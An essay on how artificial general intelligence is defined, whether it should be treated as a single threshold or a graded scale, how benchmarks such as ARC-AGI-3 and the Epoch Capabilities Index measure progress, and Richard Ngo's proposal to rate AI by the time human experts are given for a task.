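# Continuous and discrete thresholds for AGI, and measuring AI by the time a task takes

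## What AGI means and what a threshold on it would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, which require thought rather than physical skill. Definitions differ on which people and which tasks, and much of the disagreement about whether AGI has arrived, or when it will, comes from those differences.

The "general" in AGI was meant as a contrast with narrow AI, the researchers' term for systems that did one thing each. Most AI systems around 2000 were of this kind, built for tasks such as recognising zip codes, detecting credit card fraud or filtering spam. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that "AGI" caught on among colleagues who thought the field had lost sight of its original goal.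 They were reacting to projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" for people working on smaller problems.

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology, but the later usage does not come from him. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, one of its authors, came up with the phrase independently in 2001 for a book Ben Goertzel was preparing. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) dates the coinage to 2002 and credits Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss jointly. The term began as a contrast with narrow systems, and that use did not require a precise definition.

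### What the definitions leave open

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Legg and Goertzel described it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to at least match a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and how good it is at each.

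These sound like three ways of saying the same thing until someone tries to apply them.

"Humans" in the charter could mean the average adult, the average worker in the trade concerned, or the best worker in it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people vary so much in ability, schooling and access to tools. Researchers at Google DeepMind have chosen two different comparison groups. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so for English writing the group is people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The choice can greatly change how a system ranks. Most people who have finished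 school cannot program, so a system that writes a short working script would beat the median of the broad sample but might still rank near the bottom among programmers. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a much stricter definition, on which AGI must outdo "the smartest humans" at every cognitive skill.

Definitions of AGI also differ in which tasks they count. OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues point out that this may leave out abilities people associate with intelligence but don't put a price on, such as emotional intelligence. Read literally, the charter's definition also covers plumbing and surgery, though Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI means this, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude both physical skill and specialised professional knowledge, and say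 that they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". A system could meet the charter's definition while lacking some ability that every educated adult has, or it could have all of those abilities and still not meet the charter's definition.

The share of tasks is also unclear, since "most" could mean 51% or 95%. Morris and colleagues decline to set a percentage. They expect the right one to be very high but below 100%, because individual people are uneven too and still count as generally intelligent. Such wording affects forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some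 of those 69 years presumably reflect the time businesses would need to adopt the technology, but the report also finds that changing the framing within the same definition can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

Reliability gets the least attention of all. If a system completes a task correctly seven times in ten, can it do the task? The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asks for "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", but gives no figure for how reliable a system must be. Morris and colleagues dispute the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, arguing that breadth doesn't count for much when the answers are not reliably correct.

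A full definition of a threshold for AGI would look something like this: a system is AGI if, on at least a share *q* of the tasks in a list *T*, it does at least as well as *k* per cent of the people in a group *G*, in at least *r* per cent of its attempts. Changing any of these five terms changes the date when AGI arrives. Morris and colleagues set *k* at 50 and *G* at skilled adults for the level they think is closest to most earlier ideas of AGI, and leave *T* and *q* open. Hendrycks and colleagues spell out *T* at length and set *q* at 100%. In OpenAI's charter, *T* is economically valuable work, *q* is "most", and the rest is unspecified. OpenAI doesn't always use the charter's wording. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or autonomy. *Our principles*, a statement by the company's chief executive,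 Altman (2026), keeps AGI in the mission without defining it.

### Growth, words and decisions

People who argue over whether AGI is "continuous" or "discrete" may be asking any of three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. They may be asking whether AI capability grows smoothly or in jumps, whether the word "AGI" has a sharp boundary, or whether drawing a line is useful for making decisions.

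Adulthood shows that a precise threshold can be useful even when the change is gradual and the word for it is vague. Children grow up gradually, with a spurt in their teens, and no parent can name the day their child became an adult. Yet many countries set the age of majority at the 18th birthday, because polling staff have to either give someone a ballot or turn them away, and nobody could assess every voter's maturity. Conversely, no law depends on when a boy's voice breaks, even though it can happen within months and is about as sudden as any change in growing up.

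Whether AI abilities grow smoothly or in jumps is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on which ability one measures. Morris and colleagues warn that progress from one level to the next may be nonlinear, and that a system that gains the capacity to learn new skills might then improve faster. Jumps are easily confused with unevenness across abilities, which is a separate matter. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, observes in a 2026 essay that AI capabilities are "highly jagged", far above human level at some things and below it at others. She argues that if AI had advanced evenly from mouse to chimpanzee to human, the various definitions of AGI might all have been met at about the same time, and nobody would have had to choose among them. With jagged capabilities, AI could meet some definitions years before others, even if every ability improved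 steadily.

The term AGI is not meaningless, but it is hard to dispute that it lacks a sharp boundary. Toner cites serious claims from April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had already arrived, made while other serious people put it a decade or more away. More facts about the systems do not seem to settle the disagreement. In 2023, Microsoft researchers announced that they had seen "sparks" of AGI in the language model GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), both sides of the dispute that followed largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted as AGI. Sam Altman has said that he no longer thinks of AGI as "a moment in time". Toner thinks a "fuzzy cloud" of a concept does no harm while it is far off and people only want to point in its general direction, but she objects to using one now that AI is inside the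 cloud.

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to use AGI as a threshold in a commercial agreement with a great deal of money at stake. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the attempt through the companies' announcements. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, and under the arrangement Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once AGI arrived. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was far too loose to determine when that had happened. In December 2024 The Information reported, from documents OpenAI had given to investors, that the two companies had agreed to treat AGI as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of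 AGI it made. Then in April 2026 Microsoft published terms under which its licence runs through 2032 and OpenAI's payments to it run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reasonably infers from this wording that the clause is dead.

Much like the law on adulthood, the companies ended up using a date in place of a quality that nobody could test to everyone's satisfaction. AGI made a poor threshold because the parties could not tell when they had crossed it, and a more specific milestone might work better. Toner suggests naming the milestone that matters for the purpose at hand, such as fully automated AI research. Sarma and colleagues want governments to decide in advance which observations would make them revise their plans. One of their examples, AI that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, sets a threshold on a scale of time.

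### Tests, experts and units

To place a system on any scale, researchers need a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, used to compare different systems. If the tasks or their solutions were in a system's training data, a high score may show little more than memory. A system can also score well on a benchmark without doing well at anything else. Mitchell points out that a machine's score on the bar exam or a similar test does not show that it can do what a person with the same score could do. Benchmarks can also become saturated, which means that systems solve even the hardest tasks so often that the test no longer separates strong systems from very strong ones. Sarma and colleagues note that this often happens to leading benchmarks within two years of release.

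A raw score also means little by itself. If a system solves 60 tasks out of 100, the tasks may have been easy or close to impossible. Comparing the system with people makes its score easier to interpret, and people are, as Hendrycks and colleagues put it, the only existing example of general intelligence. Experts are a practical choice for this comparison because someone deciding whether to give a job to an AI system wants to know how it compares with the person who would otherwise do that job, and outperforming people who never learned the trade is not much of an achievement. The comparison also has to be fair. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Morris and colleagues are less sure about tools. They suggest that the sensible comparison for judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough may be a driver who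 has modern safety aids, since the car would replace that driver.

Comparisons of AI systems with people usually produce a ranking. A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the comparison group, but the percentile doesn't show by how much, just as the finishing order of a race doesn't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. The gain in ability from the 50th percentile to the 90th may therefore differ in size from the gain from the 90th to the 99th. Once a system outperforms everyone in the group, its rank can't rise any further, however much the system improves.

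Finishing times, by contrast, have a true zero and a constant unit, so we can say that one runner took twice as long as another. A scale with these two properties is called a ratio scale. Most percentage scores on benchmarks are not on a ratio scale, though they can look like it. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-4 a score of 27% and its 2025 successor GPT-5 a score of 57%, on a test that weights ten abilities equally. We can't conclude from these scores that GPT-5 is twice as intelligent, because a different weighting or harder questions would have produced a different ratio.

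The time that skilled people need for a task has a zero and a unit, so a four-hour task takes twice as long as a two-hour task, whoever compiled the test. This is much of the appeal of grading AI by time, as in Richard Ngo's notion of t-AGI, a system that beats most human experts who are given a certain amount of time for each task. But the ratio compares human hours, not the capability of systems. If one system can do four-hour tasks and another stops at two hours, the first can do tasks that take people twice as long. That doesn't establish whether it is twice as capable, or whether "twice as capable" means anything.

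Tasks worth measuring run from under a minute to a year or more, which is too wide a range for a linear axis to show clearly. On a vertical axis one metre tall that ends at a working year of 2,000 hours, a one-hour task sits half a millimetre above the bottom, so progress from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks is almost invisible. Charts therefore usually use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step upwards doubles the task time. The number of doublings between a task time *a* and a longer one *b* is log₂(*b*/*a*). There are 5.9 doublings from a minute to an hour, 5.3 from an hour to a 40-hour week, and 5.6 from that week to the working year, so the four times are almost evenly spaced. This spacing also fits the ordinary sense that an extra hour changes a one-hour task a great deal and a one-year task hardly at all.

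Steady growth is easy to recognise on such an axis. If the task time that systems can manage doubles every *D* months, then after *m* months it stands at

H(m) = H(0) × 2^(m/D),

and taking logarithms gives

log₂ H(m) = log₂ H(0) + m/D,

which is a straight line with slope 1/*D*. With *D* at six months, to take a round number, getting from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks would take 5.3 × 6, or about 32 months, and getting from there to one-year tasks about 34 more. Drawn on an ordinary axis, the same growth would hug the floor for years and then shoot upwards, and a reader could easily take it for a sudden jump, although the rate of doubling had never changed.

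## A single AGI line or a graded scale

The case against treating AGI as a single line has three premises. Today's AI systems meet some definitions of AGI and fail others. Their abilities are so uneven that the position of any cut-off depends on the weight given to each task. A yes-or-no label leaves out information that people need long before a system reaches the line.

### What one line leaves out

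Toner describes three people who use the word AGI and believe they agree on what it means. One means o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, with access to tools. Another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain and is conscious. The first already exists, the second doesn't, and there is no agreed test for the third.

Morris and colleagues found a similar spread when they placed published definitions on their scale of AI performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that existing chatbots were already AGI, which puts AGI at about the level of an unskilled person or slightly above. Legg's definition fits systems that match the median skilled adult, and the definition in OpenAI's charter fits systems at the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

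Language models have already crossed one much older line by passing some versions of the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Morris and colleagues conclude that passing the test was never enough to establish AGI. They may well be right, but a line is of limited use if people discover that it was in the wrong place only after a machine has crossed it.

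AI abilities are uneven, which is a reason to doubt that there is a natural place to draw a single AGI line. Defenders of a single line can reply that the disagreement is a confusion about words and that people could clear it up by agreeing on one definition, but that would work only if the line had a natural place.

Suppose a system scores 95 out of 100 at reasoning and 40 at learning from experience, and that the cut-off for AGI is an average of 70. If reasoning has weight *w* and learning has the remaining weight, the average is

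40*(1 − *w*) + 95*w* = 40 + 55*w*,

so the system counts as AGI when *w* is above about 0.55. With equal weights it scores 67.5 and fails. A system that scored 75 at both would pass whatever the weights were, so the problem comes from the unevenness and would disappear without it.

Something similar happened when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports results from tests run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. On a test of knowledge, Astra's rate of invented answers was 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%, and it also improved at long office tasks. But it got worse at a set of tasks weighted by their economic value, at scientific programming and at reasoning over long documents. Astra scored 61 on the company's overall index, the same as its predecessor. Someone who cares mostly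 about factual accuracy would consider Astra a big improvement, while someone who wants help with scientific code might prefer the old model.

Rankings can also change with the task. Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two unnamed models, publishes separate tables for different kinds of work. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology news site, gives the tables for the last week of November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall table, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the table for building the visible part of websites. GPT-6 Astra was sixth on the website table and outside the top ten overall. User preferences are only loosely related to ability, but these votes illustrate why it makes little sense to ask which model is furthest along without specifying the task.

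Hendrycks and colleagues avoid weights altogether by requiring a pass in every ability on their list, so no strength can make up for a weakness. The date of AGI then depends on the weakest ability. A system could outdo every human at nine abilities out of ten and still not be AGI because it can't form lasting memories. This definition is defensible, but someone waiting for AGI in this sense would miss most of the effects AI could have on the economy before then.

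GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57% on the scale Hendrycks and colleagues use, but neither counts as AGI under a yes-or-no test. An official who tracked only that test would have seen no change between the two models. Morris and colleagues propose defining levels on the way to AGI, each with its own tests, risks and advice on how people should work with the system. They base this approach on the levels of driving automation, which gave regulators a way to discuss policy for partly automated cars.

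A scale can still have a line marked on it, as a thermometer can have a mark at freezing point. The third premise is therefore only an objection to using the label by itself. The first two are stronger objections, because they give reasons to think that many people will have good grounds to reject the position of any single mark for AGI.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The launch of GPT-6 Astra also set off an argument about whether AGI had arrived, and much of it concerned one benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. The games involve no language or outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

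The foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its human baseline for each level of each game was the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. A machine therefore has to learn a game about as quickly as people do, and can't try everything until something works.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results under two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it retains from one request to the next. With the Standard harness, every model has the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize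 ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than at full effort with the Standard harness. The best run with the adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

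OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described how its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once it could retain its reasoning and condense its conversations. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI declared the AGI era on the basis of Astra's 99.9% score. Many outlets, including The Next Web, compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times as high. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt calling Astra "the best model we’ve ever tested".

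There are decent arguments for both harnesses. ARC Prize prefers the Standard one for comparisons because it is the same for every company's models, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But a person playing the games keeps their train of thought between moves and doesn't have to rebuild it from notes, so the adapter may be fairer for comparing Astra with people. A third set-up, in which Astra could write and run its own code, was clearly not a fair comparison with people, because ARC Prize's human players had no such tools.

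It is also unclear whether the term AGI should apply to a model alone or to a model together with the software around it. The Next Web reports that an older model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If clearing the benchmark were the threshold for AGI, Opus 5 would meet it with Nvidia's software but not alone.

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, for reasons that don't depend on the harness. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside them. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn anything a person can, just as efficiently, and its games test this on one narrow family of skills.

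The word "efficiently" in that definition is also ambiguous, so people who accept the definition could still disagree about whether a system meets it. Astra has passed the human baseline if efficiency is measured in actions. With the adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But people remain far cheaper. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the $26,098 for Astra's best Standard run would have paid for roughly 2,000 human attempts. ARC Prize also estimates the human cost from the energy a brain uses, which comes to less than a tenth of a cent per game.

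Scales are also open to such problems, since 62.7% and 99.9% are both points on a scale and are far apart. But a scale does make the disagreement easier to handle. ARC Prize now publishes both results with the conditions attached, so readers can use whichever suits their question. They have no such choice with the statement "Astra is AGI". The figures are also a snapshot, and by late November Arena's tables already included a GPT-6.2 Astra.

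### Three scales that do not use time

Three graded scales are especially useful to compare with task time because each produces its numbers differently. One ranks systems against people, one adds up scores for separate abilities, and one estimates both model ability and test difficulty from the test results alone.

"Levels of AGI", from Morris and colleagues, sorts systems by how well they perform tasks compared with people and how wide a range of tasks they can do. It has six levels of performance. Level 0 is no AI, as in a calculator. At Level 1, "Emerging", a system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Every level has a narrow and a general version. The paper rated the spelling checker Grammarly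 as Expert in its narrow field, and ChatGPT as Emerging AGI in September 2023. ChatGPT was already Competent at short essays and simple programming, but not at most tasks.

A general system's level is the highest one that it reaches on most cognitive tasks. To work it out, an assessor would rate the system on every task in a list and count how many tasks reach each level. Take ten tasks on which a system's levels are

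5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1.

Suppose a system is rated on ten tasks and reaches at least Level 1 on all ten, at least Level 2 on seven, and Level 3 on five. It is an Expert AGI if "most" tasks means at least half, a Competent AGI if it means 70%, and only an Emerging AGI if it means 90%. Morris and colleagues do not specify the share. They say that unambiguous ratings would need a standard set of tasks, which does not exist yet, so the examples they give are approximate.

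Like any percentile ranking, the levels don't show by how much a system beats people. A system can also change a lot without changing level, so in a sense the levels replace a single AGI line with five. That is an improvement for judging roughly how capable AI is, but less useful for measuring the rate of progress.

The AGI score in *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, is closer to an exam mark. The authors start from a psychological theory of how human mental abilities divide up, and take ten abilities from it. These are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each is worth ten percentage points, so

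AGI score = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀, with each *s* between 0 and 10.

A score of 100% would mean that the system matches a well-educated adult in every ability. The marks for each ability appear alongside the total, so a reader can see where a system is weak. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

The total alone can mislead. Two systems could both score 60%, one with 60% in every ability and the other with full marks in six abilities and zero in the other four. The second might be far better at some jobs and useless at many others, since most jobs draw on several abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system that scores 90% in total could still have a kind of amnesia. Equal weights are easy to understand, but there is no particular reason for hearing to count as much as reasoning.

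The score is also capped at the level of an educated adult. A system with full marks in mathematics gains no points for proving new theorems. GPT-5, the newest system in the paper, is now several generations old, so its 57% is no guide to what current systems would score.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, built its Epoch Capabilities Index to deal with a different problem. Benchmarks saturate, and companies test their models on different ones, so there is often no single test on which an old model and a new one can be compared. The index links many benchmarks together, using a method that examiners developed for comparing students who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's expected score *s* on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

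*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

Here *a* measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Epoch finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that together best fit a large table of results, rather than deciding in advance how hard each benchmark is.

Suppose *a* is 1, and model A scores 73% on one test and 27% on another. According to the formula, A is one unit above the difficulty of the first test and one unit below that of the second, so the second test is two units harder. Now suppose model B takes only the second test and scores 73%. B must be one unit above that test, which puts it two units above A and three units above the first test. The formula therefore predicts that B would score 95% on the first test. With enough tests shared between models, Epoch can put GPT-4 and a model from several years later on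 the same scale.

Saturated tests add very little to the estimate. A model five units above a test would score 99.3% and a model six units above it 99.8%, and a few faulty questions are enough to hide the difference.

The scale has no natural zero. If Epoch added ten to every capability and every difficulty, the gaps between them and all the predicted scores would stay the same. Epoch therefore fixes the numbers by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Gaps between models are meaningful, but ratios aren't. The index also reduces each model to one number, which works well to the extent that models good at one benchmark are good at the others. A model with an unusual mix of strengths will do better than the formula predicts on some tests and worse on others.

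A bigger limitation is that the index bases a benchmark's difficulty on how well AI models do, so a benchmark can count as hard even if people find it easy. For example, ordinary members of the public could solve games in ARC-AGI-3 that defeated the leading models for months. The index can rank AI systems and show whether progress is speeding up, but no number on it corresponds to what a person can do. A scale that allows that comparison has to base a task's difficulty on human performance, for example on how long people take to do it.

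### Is general intelligence all-or-nothing?

None of this would matter much if general intelligence were something a system either has or lacks. There would be a real line in nature, and scales like these would at best measure how close a system was to it.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, expects a sharp jump in capability when an AI acquires general intelligence, which he defines as the ability to form new concepts and then use them to form further ones without limit. He thinks humans have this ability because our ways of thinking can in principle model anything that can be modelled, as long as it fits in our working memory. His evidence is that scientists haven't yet found anything people are unable to model. He expects the jump because a system without this ability depends on rules of thumb that need outside correction, such as trial and error or further training,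 while a system that has it can carry on by itself.

One reply accepts most of this argument but rejects the sudden jump. Being able to model anything may be a yes-or-no property, but the traits that produce it, such as the complexity and generality of a system's learned rules, can improve smoothly and pass some threshold without anything dramatic happening. Similarly, being able to run any program in principle is a yes-or-no property of computers, but a slow computer made of electrical relays can have it and still lose to a pocket calculator at arithmetic. On this view, current language models might already be able to model anything without anyone having noticed.

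Ruthenis answers that crossing the threshold starts a new feedback loop, because the system can build on its own ideas without waiting for results from the outside world. He thinks existing scientific data may contain many discoveries nobody has made yet. His example is AI programs that predict how proteins fold better than any method people had designed by hand. His critic agrees that a new loop might start, but sees no reason why it should be more powerful than existing loops, such as AI helping researchers build better AI.

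ARC Prize's results for Astra are some evidence on this question, but they don't clearly favour either side. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. Instead it saw "a more binary-like pattern": once a leading model has worked out how a game functions, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Understanding a single game therefore seems fairly all-or-nothing. But models work out different games at different stages of their development, so the average over many games can rise gradually even if each success is sudden. It is hard to tell from these results whether one large threshold also underlies the thresholds for individual games.

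Even if Ruthenis is right, his line would be a poor way to measure AI. He believes that behaviour alone can't distinguish a weak general intelligence from a very capable system without general intelligence. The obvious test is to train a model on everything people knew up to some date and see whether it makes the discoveries that came afterwards. If the gap is only a few years, the model may succeed by combining ideas that already existed in separate fields. No human has read everything, so a person would need real insight to make the same connection. If the gap is eighty years, nearly every human would fail the test too. There may be a suitable gap in between, but Ruthenis doubts that anyone would know how to find it.

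His critic suggests removing a field from the training data, such as the study of how hard problems are to compute, and then giving the model the problems that led people to invent it. That seems a better test, although removing every trace of a field from billions of documents would be difficult. Ruthenis would rather use tools that examine a model's inner workings. Until one of these methods works, nobody could tell which side of his line a given system was on, even if the line exists and is very important.

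### Automating the last human step

Another argument for a line is that automating most of the steps in a work process helps moderately, while automating the last one helps enormously. The steps that people still do limit how fast the whole process can go.

Let *h* be the share of the original working time that still needs a human, and suppose that machines do everything else *k* times as fast. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

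1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If machines are 1,000 times as fast as people and do 90% of the work, the whole process runs about 10 times as fast as it would with people alone. At 99% it runs 91 times as fast, and at 100%, 1,000 times. Automating the final 1% therefore speeds up the process elevenfold, slightly more than automating the first 90% did. Someone who watched only the output might reasonably say that a line had been crossed, even though machines had been taking over the work at a steady rate.

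This is a good argument that a process can change abruptly, but the jump depends on automating the last step all at once. If people hand over the final 1% in small pieces, output rises steeply but continuously, reaching 500 times its original level when a tenth of that 1% is left. In practice, people often keep the last step for other reasons. For example, a company may want a person to check the result and take responsibility for it. Other steps, such as laboratory experiments, take a fixed amount of time. The formula also leaves out the number of machines. A firm that can run ten thousand copies of a system may get a large increase in output well before it stops needing people.

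The sudden change that can come when AI takes over the last step of a task is a weak argument for a single line called AGI. Translating a manual, auditing a bank and designing a drug each have a different last step, and AI will become able to do them at different times. Toner lists four milestones that could bring a sudden change: fully automated AI research, which could accelerate AI progress; AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause permanent mass unemployment; AI that no longer needs people to supply it with energy and chips; and AI that deserves moral consideration. A system might reach one of these without being close to the others. People who say "once we have AGI, everything changes" probably have one of these milestones in mind, and their claim would be easier to debate if they said which.

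### Contracts and safety rules

The most practical argument for a single line is that some decisions have only two outcomes, which is also the reason for a voting age. A licence has either expired or not, and a developer has to either release a model or hold it back. Settling such questions with a graded scale requires someone to choose a cutoff on it.

That is a sound argument for having lines, but AGI worked badly as a line for OpenAI and Microsoft. The two companies were relying on it less by October 2025. That month, Microsoft announced that its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service would last until AGI, but that its rights to the models and products would last through 2032 and cover any models that came after AGI. Willison records that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until a panel of experts verified AGI,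 or through 2030 if the panel had not done so by then.

The panel was a response to OpenAI's conflict of interest. OpenAI would be the one to declare AGI, and a declaration would have ended some of Microsoft's rights, so Microsoft had good reason to want someone else to check the claim.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding on it had not changed. The terms that Microsoft published two months later do not mention AGI. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can offer its products through any cloud provider. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Neither company has explicitly said that the AGI clause is gone, but Willison and The Verge both concluded that it is, and the clause no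 longer seems to have a function.

Replacing AGI with a benchmark score would not have solved the problem. The Next Web reports that Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 98.6% in the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists and 99.99% in the published version, while ARC Prize's own figures were 62.7% and 99.9%. Whether Astra had met a contract trigger set at 99% would have depended on which figure was used. Fortune found that OpenAI had also altered five other figures in its announcement after publishing it. Astra's reported rate of invented answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI offers a more innocent explanation, that test conditions are often still changing in the last hours before a launch. In either case, a trigger that depends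 on a score needs fixed test conditions and an independent tester.

AI developers have mostly avoided using AGI as a trigger in their safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has separate thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons, for cyberattacks, and for AI that can improve itself. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for individual dangerous abilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be dangerous even if it failed at most office jobs, so a rule that took effect only at AGI might come too late. People can still disagree about whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds, but they can test for the ability directly, and the developer can add safeguards without first deciding whether the model is generally intelligent.

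## Defining AI by the time human experts are given

A developer can use a threshold for one dangerous ability to decide when to add safeguards, but not to measure how capable a system is overall. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a scale for general capability in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). A system is a *t*-AGI when, "on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts" who are given time *t* for each task. This replaces the single AGI threshold with one for every length of time, so a system can be a 1-minute AGI without being a 1-hour AGI.

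### The clauses of the definition

An AGI threshold has five terms, such as the list of tasks and the comparison group, and Ngo adds a sixth, the time that people have. He compares systems with experts and uses "most" for both the share of tasks and the share of experts. One reader took "most" to mean more than half in each case. Ngo probably meant the same for experts, since he refers to a "median expert" in a reply. He gives examples of cognitive tasks but no full list, and he doesn't say how often a system has to win.

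"Beats" refers to the quality of the work, so completing a task isn't enough. In the discussion below the essay, Ngo expected that AI would soon write passable summaries of very long books, but that it would take significantly longer to beat the summary a median expert could write in a month.

Ngo chooses experts because most humans can barely play chess or program, so he doesn't think beating "most humans" at either means much. He doubts that the experts' exact skill level makes much difference. That holds if AI systems go quickly from beating the median expert to beating the best ones, but not in a field where this takes years.

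The time limit applies only to the people. A system can run for any length of time and in any number of copies, so one that took a week over work that experts do in an hour could still be a 1-hour AGI. When Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, objected that it would be cheating to hold only the people to one second, Ngo replied that this comparison was the whole point of the framework. He suggests that a principled way to handle computing power would be to ask what fraction of the world's supply a system needs for the task. But he expects this will rarely matter, because a system that can do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible fraction. That is another empirical claim, and it would be wrong if the best results came only from extremely expensive runs.

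### From one second to one year

Ngo describes six steps on the scale. The table gives two of his examples for most steps. It also gives the number of doublings from the previous step, counting a day as eight working hours and a month as 20 working days.

| Time the experts have | Tasks at which the system would need to win | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | answering a trivia question; predicting what happens when you push a string | |
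| 1 minute | answering questions about a short text; blurring an image in Photoshop | 5.9 |
| 1 hour | sitting an exam; diagnosing a patient | 5.9 |
| 1 day | reviewing a scientific paper; developing a new app | 3.0 |
| 1 month | writing a new operating system; founding a startup | 4.3 |
| 1 year | basically everything | 3.6 |

The steps aren't equally spaced. Going from a minute to an hour takes about twice as many doublings as going from an hour to a day. A step's practical importance doesn't depend simply on the number of doublings either. Ngo puts most tasks in white-collar jobs at the 1-hour step, so a system that reached it and went no further would still matter a great deal to the economy.

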